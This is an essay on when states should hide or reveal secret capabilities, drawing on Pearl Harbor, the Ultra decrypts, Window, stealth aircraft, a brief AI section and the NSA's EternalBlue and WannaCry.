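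Voters could perhaps agree in advance to a general rule that governments hide their codebreaking in wartime, which is the sort of consent that theories of democratic secrecy look for. They could not agree to this use of the rule because they didn't know about it. The closest substitute was Dewey's consent. He was hostile, suspicious and strongly motivated to reject a bad excuse, so his decision to keep the secret after reading the reasons for it carries some weight. But he could not check what Marshall told him, including the convenient claim that the messages had not mentioned Hawaii in time. It would have been better to let a few senior members of both parties read the intercepts in private and ask questions.

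The reason for secrecy mostly expired when Japan surrendered. A congressional committee investigating Pearl Harbor released the text of the letter in December 1945 despite Marshall's protests, according to a newspaper report from the time, *Pearl Harbour Muddle* (Papers Past). Voters learned of the exchange about thirteen months after the election, when Roosevelt was already dead.

### The police messages of 1941

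In the summer of 1941, battalions of the Order Police, Germany's militarised regular police force, followed the army into the Soviet Union and shot civilians in enormous numbers. They reported the killings to Berlin by radio, using hand ciphers much simpler than Enigma. Benson, in *SIGINT and the Holocaust*, says that the British and French had broken into these ciphers in 1938, and lists some of the messages from July and August 1941. One unit reported shooting 1,153 Jews at Slonim, and a task force with Police Battalion 320 reported 4,200. JTA's *Expert on Nazi War Criminals Says British Knew* adds that on 7 August the police commander in the central sector reported 30,000 executions since his men had arrived in Russia. Benson says that most of those victims were Jews.

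Churchill, who received a daily summary of important decrypts, spoke about the killings on the radio on 24 August. He said that German police troops were carrying out "scores of thousands" of executions and that whole districts were "being exterminated". "We are in the presence of a crime without a name," he added. He described the victims as Russian patriots and did not say that the police were singling out Jews.

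The broadcast was riskier than sinking a convoy after a reconnaissance flight, because no flight could explain how Britain got the information. In *Eavesdropping on Hell*, a U.S. Department of Defense history, Robert Hanyok writes that the police decrypts were Britain's only source on the massacres in the western Soviet Union. He thinks Churchill overlooked the danger of exposing that source.

German procedures changed soon afterwards. On 12 September (13 September according to The Independent), Kurt Daluege, the head of the Order Police, told his units to stop reporting executions by radio. Benson says he wanted the figures sent by courier instead. The police also began switching to a new cipher that month and finished by early November. Hanyok says the new cipher was easier to break than the old one, while The Independent, citing Hinsley's official history, says it was harder and temporarily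 baffled Bletchley. The codebreakers may have lost the messages briefly and then found the new cipher weaker than the old one.

British codebreakers believed that the broadcast was partly responsible for both changes, and Hanyok calls this probable. The timing fits, but Daluege might have wanted to keep reports of mass murder off the radio anyway. If the broadcast was the cause, it did little lasting damage to the codebreaking, since Bletchley went on reading police messages. The greater loss was evidence about the killings, because units sent fewer reports by radio in 1942. The broadcast was meant to expose the shootings, but it probably made later ones harder to follow.

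Officials also had to protect Bletchley's ability to read Enigma. The German armed forces sometimes repeated text from police messages in Enigma, which gave Bletchley the guessed phrases it needed to break Enigma messages. If German investigators had found that one cipher was broken, they might also have looked harder at the others. The Germans later replaced a weak police cipher and kept trusting Enigma, but nobody in London could have counted on that in August 1941.

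### Could disclosure have saved lives?

Breitman's *Official Secrets* (1998) brought the police decrypts to wide attention and argued that Britain should have done much more with them. He thought Churchill should have told the world and warned Jews in countries such as Romania and Bulgaria, which the Germans had not yet occupied. Publicity would probably have come too late for people the police were already rounding up. But people with months to prepare might have hidden or left, and neighbours or officials who knew what deportation could lead to might have behaved differently.

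Hanyok gives most weight to the danger of losing the ability to read Enigma messages. In 1941 Ultra was almost the only advantage Britain had, and its loss could have weakened the Allies against Germany everywhere. He also notes that Allied leaders expected the Germans to use any statement about Jewish victims as propaganda. Benson stresses that the decrypts were far from the only source of information about the killings. During 1942 the Polish underground, the Czechs, the Red Cross and the Swedes all reported that the Germans were murdering Jews. The Allies jointly condemned the killing late that year, but it continued.

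The joint declaration is decent evidence that condemning the Germans would not have stopped them. It is much weaker evidence against Breitman's proposal to warn people who might still escape. The existence of a report also did not mean that people believed it. Benson quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who knew nothing about systematic extermination before 1944 despite having access to official information in London and Washington. No Allied intelligence service had a section working on the subject. An authoritative British statement in 1941 might have made later reports easier to believe, but it is impossible to know whether it would have saved many lives.

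The decrypts would not have revealed everything because, according to Benson, they gave no clear picture of the death camps. The British read daily returns from Auschwitz in 1942 and 1943, but the figures were misleadingly low because they covered only prisoners whom the SS had kept for slave labour. The SS sent most arriving Jews straight to the gas chambers without registering them.

Security was a good reason to hide the source, the exact figures and the names of units, but it poorly explains why the broadcast left out Jews. Churchill had already mentioned police troops and tens of thousands of executions, and both details pointed towards the police's own messages. German investigators would have learned very little more from hearing that many of the victims were Jews. Hanyok suggests that Churchill may not yet have understood how far the police were targeting Jews. Whatever the explanation,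 a Jewish listener in Bucharest would have heard about a danger to Russians rather than to Jews. Once reports were coming in from the Polish underground, Britain had another source it could cite.

The secrecy also extended to parts of the Allied governments. In January 1942, The Independent reports, Foreign Office official Roger Allen wrote that the facts about what the Germans were doing in Russia would probably never come out. Colleagues elsewhere in Whitehall had been receiving some of those facts since the previous summer. American intelligence did not get the police decrypts until 1943. After the war, prosecutors at Nuremberg had access to the decrypts but could not use them in court, for security reasons. Benson thinks the case hardly needed them. That is probably right for the leading Nazis, but the decrypts might have mattered more against the members of a particular battalion. The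 reason for secrecy was also much weaker by then, because the police force that had used the cipher no longer existed.

### The silence until 1974

The people who ran British codebreaking wanted to keep Ultra secret forever. *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) uses government files to set out their reasons. GCHQ, the post-war successor to Bletchley, wanted to use the same methods against future enemies. Its officials also feared that Germans who learned about Ultra would claim they had not been "well and fairly beaten", and would revive the kind of betrayal myth that had helped fascist parties after 1918. Another suggested motive, which Aldrich mentions, is that some countries, especially in Africa, still used Enigma and similar machines for diplomatic messages after the war, and Britain and the United States were reading them.

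The need to protect methods was the best of the reasons for secrecy in 1945. Secrecy protected them less well from the Soviet Union than officials presumably thought, since a Soviet agent had been taking decrypts out of Bletchley during the war. The worry about German opinion had nothing to do with ciphers, and it seems too weak a reason to ask every historian of the war to write a false account. Michael Howard, an official historian, still heard that reason in 1958. The owners of old Enigma machines would certainly have replaced them if they had heard about Ultra. Whether that justified the silence depends on whether Britain was entitled to read their messages, and the public could not debate this without knowing that the practice existed.

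The British government also used its official war histories to hide Ultra, and Aldrich calls them "the last deception operation of the Second World War". On 31 July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, Britain's main forum for high-level intelligence, advised that nobody should ever disclose Ultra. Its members realised that a historian who compared German and British papers would notice how fast Allied commanders had reacted to German moves. They therefore arranged for official historians to learn about Ultra, sign a document about concealing it and write their accounts without revealing it.

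Churchill's history of the war caused a smaller problem, which officials handled more sensibly. He wanted to quote his wartime telegrams, but GCHQ worried that the exact wording would help the Russians decipher other British messages. Menzies raised this with him over dinner in June 1948. Churchill was unimpressed but agreed to paraphrase, which addressed an identifiable risk and still let readers learn what he had written to Roosevelt and Stalin.

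The general ban did much more harm. Readers of the official histories would have attributed commanders' decisions to judgement or luck when they were based on decrypts. Howard considered the Battle of the Atlantic "unintelligible" without the codebreaking on both sides. Sir John Slessor, a former head of the RAF, spent twenty years trying to get the ban lifted because of its effect on military history. By 1969 a committee of senior officials agreed that the existing official histories were misleading.

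The authorities expected all of the tens of thousands of people who had worked on Ultra and deception to stay silent, including the engineers and operators behind Bletchley's codebreaking machines. An engineer who had solved a hard problem in building one could not publish the design, mention it to an employer or object when someone else took credit for a similar idea, and other engineers could not learn from the work. The Polish mathematicians who had made the first breakthrough also had to wait for recognition. A book in Polish told some of their story in 1967, but few people outside Poland noticed.

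The secret had been partly public since 1945. Marshall's letter to Dewey mentioned German codes as well as Japanese ones, and he begged the Pearl Harbor committee to cut the references to German codes. Time reported that the committee refused, and that the Germans first learned from the publication that the Allies had broken their code. But *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007) reports that Germany's wartime code makers did not accept until 1974 that Enigma had failed. Marshall had not named the machine, so people who trusted it could assume he meant something else.

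Embarrassment did more to end the silence than any review of the original reasons for it. In 1968 Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who had worked for the Secret Intelligence Service, published memoirs that made his British colleagues look incompetent. Burke Trend, the Cabinet Secretary, and Dick White, who oversaw British intelligence, wanted to restore its reputation with an account of its wartime successes. Trend proposed a history that would explain what intelligence had achieved but not how. Officials could have considered this compromise twenty years earlier, but as long as governments still used Enigma, revealing even that Britain had broken it would have warned them.

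Other writers were also close to uncovering the story, and the old machines were wearing out. The government decided not to oppose Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, which appeared in 1974, five years before the first volume of Hinsley's official history. During those five years, readers had only the memoirs to rely on, and the false story about Coventry spread.

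## Weapons hidden and weapons put on show

British commanders could use Ultra repeatedly because a well-disguised attack did not reveal it. Window, another British secret, would be exposed the first night anyone used it. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that Window was the codename for strips of aluminium foil that produced false echoes, much like those of aircraft, on enemy radar screens. Any German who picked up a strip after a raid could figure out how it worked, and the Luftwaffe could then use it against British radar. According to the museum, the Germans had considered the same idea but had not pursued it because they feared that the RAF would copy them.

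### Sixteen months of waiting for Window

In April 1942 the Chiefs of Staff agreed to use Window, according to the official history by Webster and Frankland (1961), *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, then pointed out that it would disrupt the radar in night fighters as well as the radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns. The Chiefs withdrew their permission because they wanted to protect Britain's own night fighters. By then the air force was gossiping about Window so freely that the gossip had inspired a cartoon in the Daily Mirror, and officials decided to spread a rumour that the trials had failed.

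In October 1942 British scientific intelligence reported that it was "certain" the Germans understood the principle of Window, foil strips dropped from aircraft to confuse radar. The scientist Sir Henry Tizard argued that the secret was out and that the RAF should start using Window at once. Sir Sholto Douglas, who commanded Britain's fighters, still feared what German bombers could do with it. Arthur Harris's bombers had the most to gain, but his deputy did not press for Window at a meeting that November, and the Air Ministry postponed it again.

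By the following March the Air Staff estimated that Window would save about a third of the bombers the Germans were shooting down. But the factories had made too little of it, in the wrong size, and the Chiefs of Staff then decided to wait until the Allies had landed in Sicily. At the deciding meeting on 15 July 1943 Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, was still worried about people who had endured the raids of 1940 and 1941. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, replied that the German bomber force was "weak, badly trained and fully extended". Churchill took responsibility for the decision, and British crews first dropped Window on the night of 24 July, over Hamburg.

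Webster and Frankland's figures for bombers that failed to return give a rough idea of the effect:

| Major raids, 1943 | Sorties | Missing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Ruhr, March to July (before Window) | 18,506 | 872 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, four raids, 24 July to 2 August | 3,095 | 86 | 2.8% |
| All German targets, 24 July to 18 November (including Hamburg) | 17,021 | 695 | 4.1% |

The benefit was large at first but shrank quickly. The loss rates in the four Hamburg raids were 1.5%, 2.2%, 3.5% and 4%. By the second raid, German controllers had mostly stopped directing fighters to individual bombers and were broadcasting the course and height of the whole stream, leaving pilots to find targets by eye. Excluding the Hamburg raids, the loss rate for the period was about 4.4%, not far below the Ruhr figure. Webster and Frankland still think Window helped a good deal, because the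 later raids went deeper into Germany, which would otherwise have raised losses.

Portal calculated that using Window from April 1943 to mid-July might have saved 230 British bombers and their crews, compared with 16 German ones. A heavy bomber carried seven men, so the delay in those months alone may have led to the death or capture of as many as 1,600 airmen. The true number was probably lower, because Portal's figure amounts to a third of the losses for more than three months, and the Germans began adapting to Window within days.

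The delay still looks like a mistake. In the earlier test, V > p × L, the chance of exposure, p, was effectively 1, because using Window meant showing it to the enemy. L was the damage the Germans could do by copying it, which depended on the size of their bomber force. That force had been shrinking for months before the decline had much influence on the discussions in London. Secrecy was also achieving less than its defenders thought, because the Germans already understood the principle and were holding back mainly for fear of imitation. After July 1943 they made little effective use of Window.

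That judgement is based only on the interests of the two air forces. The first raid killed about 1,500 people in Hamburg, and Window let Bomber Command keep returning with tolerable losses until it had devastated the city. Someone who thinks those raids were wrong has no reason to wish Window had been used sooner.

### When a secret is worth spending

Window kept some of its value after the Germans had seen it, but other weapons can become useless once the enemy learns about them. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, two American political scientists, call these clandestine capabilities. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of reported American efforts to disable North Korean missiles electronically before launch. If the North Koreans find the weakness that such an attack exploits, they can repair it. A new tank, by contrast, still works after the enemy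 has learned about it.

The main argument for revealing a secret weapon is deterrence. A government that doesn't know about its rival's best weapons will overestimate its own chances in a war, and may start one it would otherwise have avoided. Both sides can make this mistake at once if both are hiding weapons. Green and Long take their title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks it, but does not tell the Americans. The real Soviet Union came close to this. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that it fielded its own version, called Perimetr, and did not disclose it for some time.

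A government could announce that it has such a weapon without giving proof, but the rival may not believe it. A demonstration is more convincing but gives the rival more help in finding a countermeasure. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that two conditions help determine which risk a state will accept. One is whether the state could achieve the same result by other means. A state with five ways of finding enemy submarines can still find them if a rival counters one. The other is how well the adversary could respond, which depends on its money and bureaucracy as well as its engineers.

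A secret capability should stay hidden if it is irreplaceable and easy to counter. Green and Long's example is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s, known from East German intelligence sources, for disrupting Soviet military command, including nuclear command. At the other extreme, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications, which exposed Soviet lies about the incident. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence force disliked reform and would have found it expensive to change its whole communications system. Mixed cases, such as an irreplaceable capability that would take the enemy ten years to counter, require judgement.

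The theory applies mainly to peacetime. In International Security's 2021 podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, Long says that a state fighting a major war will use what it has. Revealing a weapon in a crisis may make the rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness that the weapon exploits and return to the dispute two years later. In a long peacetime rivalry, disclosure can influence what the rival builds. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, see more use for disclosure in a crisis. They list three situations where it might help: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of nerve, and to compensate for battlefield weakness. Long's objection is strongest when the dispute can easily reopen, since the rival's later repairs matter less after a settlement that is hard to undo.

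### Finding Soviet submarines

Green and Long test the theory on American efforts to track Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the Americans were very good at this, and it gave them warning of Soviet war preparations that they could not easily get elsewhere. They also expected the Soviets to counter the tracking fairly easily, for instance by building quieter submarines. Both conditions favoured secrecy, and the United States kept the capability secret.

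The Soviets learned of the tracking anyway, though the American public did not. A spy ring led by John Walker of the US Navy gave the secret away. According to Long, the Soviets then built missiles with a much longer range and kept their submarines near home, where other forces could protect them. The Americans needed years to recover part of the advantage they had lost.

By the 1980s the Americans were confident that the Soviets would struggle to build truly quiet submarines, even if the Soviets knew a lot about how their submarines were being found. Heads of the US Navy began to discuss their ability to find Soviet submarines much more openly, including before Congress. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American industrial and military strength and make clear that it was too high to climb. Long considers the disclosure "fairly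 effective".

The case fits the theory, but it is a single case and parts of it have other explanations. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that longer-range missiles allowed the Soviets to follow their old preference for defence, so they might have brought their submarines home without Walker's help. The contrast between silence in the 1960s and openness in the 1980s is also a little too simple. CNA's *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that official statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect American attacks on these submarines. The strategist Bernard Brodie, in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, distinguished displays of intention from displays of capability, which partly reconciles the two accounts. The Soviets could have known for years that the Americans meant to hunt their submarines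 without knowing how well they could do it.

### Showing the effect and hiding the mechanism

A state may be able to get some of both benefits by revealing what a weapon does while concealing how it works. Holmes suggests that a navy could show that it can hit ships at a certain range but keep the technical data secret. Green and Long believe the United States did something like this with stealth, the techniques that make an aircraft hard to detect. American officials let the Soviets learn that stealth worked and allegedly fed them false details about it. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it.

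Complete secrecy also causes practical problems for a weapon's owner. Holmes warns that crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic conditions will use it badly. Mahnken relates that the French developed the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun, so secretly in the 1860s that they had little chance to learn how to use it before they fought Prussia, and it made little difference in the war. Modern planners face a similar difficulty, because many participants in classified war games are not allowed to know about the most secret weapons, which appear in the game as what one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust". Like Harris with the intelligence on German oil, they have to trust something that nobody will explain to them.

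### Three bombers and a rigged test

Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, considers a more aggressive use of disclosure, in which a government reveals a weapon to make a rival spend money defending against it. He suggests considering five things first: how much the rival cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly it can find a counter, how much that will cost, and how soon the revealing side can make its next move. A counter that is expensive but quick to find gives reasons both for and against disclosure. If a counter is slow and expensive, disclosure may strain the rival's budget more than it reduces the weapon's effectiveness.

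The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly. The aircraft would fly very low to get under Soviet radar. American strategists expected it to encourage the Soviets to keep spending heavily on air defence, which already took about 15% of their military budget. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said in 1987 that America's ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had forced the Soviets to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. It's hard to know how much of that spending the bombers caused, because the Soviets had already spent more on air defence than on nuclear weapons from 1945 to the early 1960s, before the B-1 was built.

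Stealth aircraft were partly secret and partly public from the beginning. The American press reported the first studies in 1975. In August 1980, during a presidential election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology, partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 and partly because the programme would soon need a budget too large to hide. The government still concealed the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, which entered service in 1983. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, was so reluctant to expose it that the Air Force left it out of the 1986 raid on Libya. The Pentagon unveiled it on 10 November 1988, just after the presidential election. The Reagan administration had waited until then because it had accused Carter's of playing politics with stealth in 1980.

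The Air Force acknowledged its larger stealth bomber, the B-2, but kept its design secret. It ranked security above the aircraft's performance, schedule and cost, and secrecy may have added 10–15% to the price. Members of Congress suspected that the Pentagon was using classification to avoid scrutiny, and in 1986 the Air Force published the programme's total cost. This gave legislators a figure they needed without telling Soviet engineers how to detect the aircraft.

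Mahnken reports that Soviet spending on air defence rose by 8% a year after the F-117 entered service. The Soviets knew that stealth existed but lacked the details they needed to defeat it, which is roughly what a strategy of imposing costs requires. The Americans could also watch the response, because Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, was spying for them. In 1985 American intelligence judged that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable for at least another decade. As with the Enigma messages that revealed German suspicions, a good source inside the other side made it much easier to judge how much harm disclosure would do.

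The Homing Overlay Experiment went beyond selective disclosure into fraud. In four tests in 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to hit a missile warhead in flight with an interceptor. In Mahnken's account, the directors planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The first three interceptors missed by too much for the trick to work. For the fourth test, the directors removed the explosive but illuminated the target to make it easier for the interceptor's heat sensors to find, and the interceptor hit it. Officials reported a success. The deception was originally meant to hide the real state of American missile defence from the Soviets, and later to make them waste money on a response.

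There is little evidence that the test achieved this. Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin saying that his leaders took American missile defence seriously, but Dobrynin was describing their reaction to President Reagan's plans, and American strength in computers would have worried them even without a rigged test. The Pentagon dropped the deception partly because exposure would have damaged the reputation for technical superiority that it was trying to exploit. According to the headline of a 1993 New York Times report that Mahnken cites, the test fooled the Kremlin "and Congress", which had to decide whether to pay for the programme. The false test result corrupted information that legislators needed to do their job, whereas the B-2 fact sheet withheld information from them that would have helped an enemy.

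### Does disclosure spread the technology?

Green and Long's conditions concern an adversary who counters a capability, but an adversary might also copy it, as the British feared with Window, and so might a third country. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised these "technological diffusion risks" in *Correspondence* (2020), an exchange with Green and Long. The risks change the calculation because a state that could accept losing a capability to countermeasures may still be unable to accept others having it.

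This is more serious when the hard part is having the idea, as it almost entirely was with foil strips. The Soviets read about stealth in 1975 but still had no effective answer in the late 1980s, because they lacked the sensors, measuring ranges and computing. A physical example helps a copier more than an announcement does. After Serbian missiles shot down an F-117 in 1999, the Serbs reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia, whose scientists used them to improve air defences. So it may be safe to announce a weapon when it is not safe to sell it, or even to use it.

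### Which conditions hold for AI?

Jensen and colleagues include AI-powered systems among the technologies that states must choose to reveal or conceal, but for AI that choice should distinguish the software flaws a model finds from its skill at finding them. Long's standard example of something easy to counter is a software flaw, which a programmer may be able to fix by changing a few lines of code. The model's skill is much harder to counter, because it can still look for other flaws after one is repaired. A developer can therefore reveal the skill at fairly low risk of losing it, while publishing an unrepaired flaw would give up the advantage of knowing about it.

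Copying is the bigger worry when a developer reveals a general skill. Rivals who see a demonstration learn that the goal is reachable, and may then fund an approach they had doubted. An essay in War on the Rocks describes how defence technology companies need publicity to attract investors, and how their videos and public tests help rivals such as China estimate American capabilities. Unlike the managers of the F-117 programme, AI developers often have to impress investors, so they may reveal more than a government weighing only deterrence and countermeasures would choose to.

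There is also a safety argument for secrecy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* draws on a model of technological races in which a leader with a large lead can put more resources into safety, and spies reduce that lead. But it also warns that secrecy could make AI systems more opaque, which may increase the risks they pose. Whether the benefit outweighs that risk depends heavily on how long the lead would last. American intelligence expected stealth to give at least a decade's advantage over Soviet air defences. If a rival laboratory could match a new model within months, hiding it would give the developer only those months for extra safety work, and outsiders would be unable to examine the model during that time.

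## Software flaws: government stockpiles and the norms of responsible disclosure

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Someone who finds one can write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to break into a computer, and keep using it until the software's maker learns of the flaw and issues a patch. Much like the codebreakers at Bletchley, a government with a zero-day can read what its targets believe is private, but if it is careless, they may notice and shut it out everywhere at once.

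The big difference is that the government's own citizens run the same software. British forces did not use German Enigma machines, so Britain lost nothing by leaving Enigma's weaknesses unfixed. An American agency that finds a flaw in Windows has found a way into American hospitals and banks as well as foreign ministries. The radar chaff called Window posed a similar danger to British radar, but that danger had no quick fix. Once someone reports a software flaw, the maker can often fix it for all its customers, including the government's targets.

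The earlier test for using a secret, V > p × L, leaves out this danger. Roughly, keeping a flaw secret for another year is worthwhile only if V > q × D, where V is the value of a year's intelligence from the flaw, q is the chance that someone else gets hold of it and attacks during that year, and D is the damage that an earlier patch would have prevented. If V is 10 and D is 200, the agency should disclose the flaw once q exceeds 5%. Most of the damage falls on people who have never heard of the flaw, not on the agency that benefits from keeping it secret.

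### Private reports and public deadlines

Independent researchers who find flaws also have to decide whom to tell. The obvious choice is to tell the software's maker privately and wait for a patch, but the wait could be very long. Customers can't complain about a danger they don't know about, so a company may prefer to have its programmers work on something else. In the 1990s some researchers lost patience and began posting flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. This practice, known as full disclosure, pressured companies and let users take precautions, but it also gave attackers the details before anyone had a fix.

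Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between keeping a flaw secret and publishing it immediately. The finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or a deadline, commonly 90 days. If a flaw affects many companies' products, or the finder can't get a reply, a coordinator can pass messages between the finder and the companies. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center in the United States. Sridhar, Householder and colleagues (2021) studied its work in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, using records of 434,000 emails that had passed through it since 1993.

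Without a deadline, the maker alone decides how long the flaw stays secret. A company that knows the details will be published in 90 days has a reason to start work now. The finder also can't be sure that nobody else knows, so every extra week of silence may leave users exposed to someone who is already exploiting the flaw. But the finder must sometimes publish before a slow company has fixed the flaw, which harms that company's customers. A single deadline also doesn't fit every product, because 90 days is generous for a website that its owner can update in an afternoon but short for hospital equipment that a technician has to update in person.

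### How the US government decides

An intelligence agency that keeps a zero-day for years has set no deadline for disclosing it. In 2010 the US government created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies weigh the competing interests, or "equities", in keeping a flaw secret or reporting it to the software's maker. The security researcher Bruce Schneier described the process in a 2017 essay, *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, when most of its details were still secret.

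In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, made some of the criteria public by publishing a list of questions that officials ask. They include how widely critical infrastructure uses the vulnerable system, how much risk the flaw creates if left unpatched, how badly the government needs the intelligence, and how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. These correspond fairly well to D, V and q. Intelligence officials call a flaw that only they could find or use NOBUS, for "nobody but us", and the case for keeping a flaw secret is much stronger if it really is NOBUS.

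Daniel said that the government disclosed the "overwhelming majority" of the flaws it found, and Michael Rogers, then director of the NSA, put the share at 91%. But the remaining 9% could include most of the risk, because the flaws most useful for spying tend to be the most dangerous when others use them. The percentage also doesn't show how long an agency used a flaw before reporting it. An agency could exploit a flaw for five years, lose control of it, warn the software's maker and still count it as disclosed.

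Schneier did not know whether every flaw went through the process, or whether officials ever reviewed a decision to keep one secret. He proposed limiting secrecy to six months, with a possible six-month extension in exceptional cases. He argued that flaws are so plentiful that the government could meet its needs from a steady supply of new ones and have each fixed in turn. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at the White House, had already recommended periodic reviews and more outside oversight, and members of Congress introduced a bill with similar aims in 2017.

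A time limit seems right even if six months is the wrong number. Officials who decided to keep a flaw in 2012 could not have known how many hospitals would depend on the software in 2017, or how well their own agency would guard the exploit.

### EternalBlue

For more than five years, the NSA used EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. According to former employees in the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the people who deployed it marvelled at its power and at the damage it could do if it got out. Some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. One former employee called the intelligence the tool could gather "unreal", which helps explain why the agency kept it.

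A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which Schneier links to Russia, obtained NSA tools and began publishing them in August 2016. When the NSA realised that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue the following month. The warning did a lot of good, because publication without a patch would have exposed far more computers.

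The NSA did not tell the public what it had told Microsoft. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* quotes Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, complaining that no senior official had announced that this flaw was especially serious. Microsoft rated the patch "critical", but a hospital's computer staff had no way of knowing that thieves already had a working exploit built by the NSA. Telling them would have confirmed the theft and the NSA's role. Since the thieves already had the tool, the secrecy by then was mostly protecting the agency from embarrassment.

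On 12 May 2017, a criminal program called WannaCry used the flaw to spread between computers, locking their files and demanding payment. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England, it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services. It locked 34 of them out of devices, and most of the others shut down systems as a precaution. Five hospitals' emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere. Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at over 19,000. The damage could have been much worse if a security researcher had not activated a "kill switch" on the evening of 12 May, which stopped WannaCry from locking more computers.

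The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) estimated the cost to the health service at £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT support. Nobody had collected proper data during the attack, and almost all of the £73 million rests on assumptions about how much help each organisation needed afterwards. The estimate is therefore better evidence of a cost in the tens of millions than of the exact figure.

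The health service shares the blame. The National Audit Office found that NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent out alerts about the patch in March and April. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Most infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch was available to them. Properly managed firewalls would have protected even unpatched machines. Some trusts would probably have been vulnerable however early the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw. But a patch from 2012 would have had five years, instead of two months, to reach hospital computers through routine updates and new purchases. Some machines remained unpatched even after the worldwide emergency, and the same flaw helped another attack, NotPetya, spread in June 2017.

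After WannaCry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for "stockpiling" flaws. Fortune (2017) quotes him comparing the theft of the NSA's exploit to "the U.S. military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". A stolen exploit is worse than a stolen missile in one way, because the thief leaves the original in place and the owner may not notice for months. The comparison also misses the main complaint against the NSA, which is that it could have made the exploit harmless at any time by reporting the flaw to Microsoft.

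Theft may not have been the first way the NSA lost its monopoly. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a group with links to China had used some NSA-linked exploits almost a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, according to The Hacker News' *nsa hacking tools*. An agency will therefore underestimate q if it considers only whether another researcher will notice the flaw. It should also include the chance of theft and the chance that a target will record an attack and learn from it.

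### How often does someone else find the same flaw?

Different people do find the same flaw independently. The Heartbleed flaw sat for years in OpenSSL, a program that protected much of the world's web traffic, until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014. Two 2017 studies of how often this happens produced quite different estimates.

Lillian Ablon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had unusual access to a private group that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, she treats the group's 207 exploits, from 2002 to 2016, as a stand-in for a government stockpile. For each year, the study calculated the share of flaws in the group's stock that someone else had made public. It then removed those flaws, added the group's new finds and repeated the calculation. The median share was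 5.7% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked instead at 2,679 flaws that people had reported to software makers, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
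| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Schneier's essay cites this project's earlier result that 15 to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year, and people still repeat that range. The team lowered its figures in October 2017 after checking the records by hand. In some of the apparent rediscoveries in Chrome, Google's automatic testing system or a single person had reported the same flaw twice.

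Neither study measures exactly what a government needs to know. RAND's method detects a rediscovery only when it becomes public, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics are more worried about adversaries who find a flaw and keep quiet. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only if they came before the maker's patch, since there is little reason to report a flaw after that. Makers' records also miss some rediscoveries; OpenSSL's record, for example, credits only one of Heartbleed's two discoverers. On the other hand, everyone in Herr's data chose to report the flaw, which protects the public.

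NSA staff reply that the agency uses whole classes of flaw that outside researchers don't know about. The Shadow Brokers' leak is a small test of this. Someone had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak in use, and the maker had patched it. That would be a rate of 20%, but nobody outside the agency knows how typical those five were.

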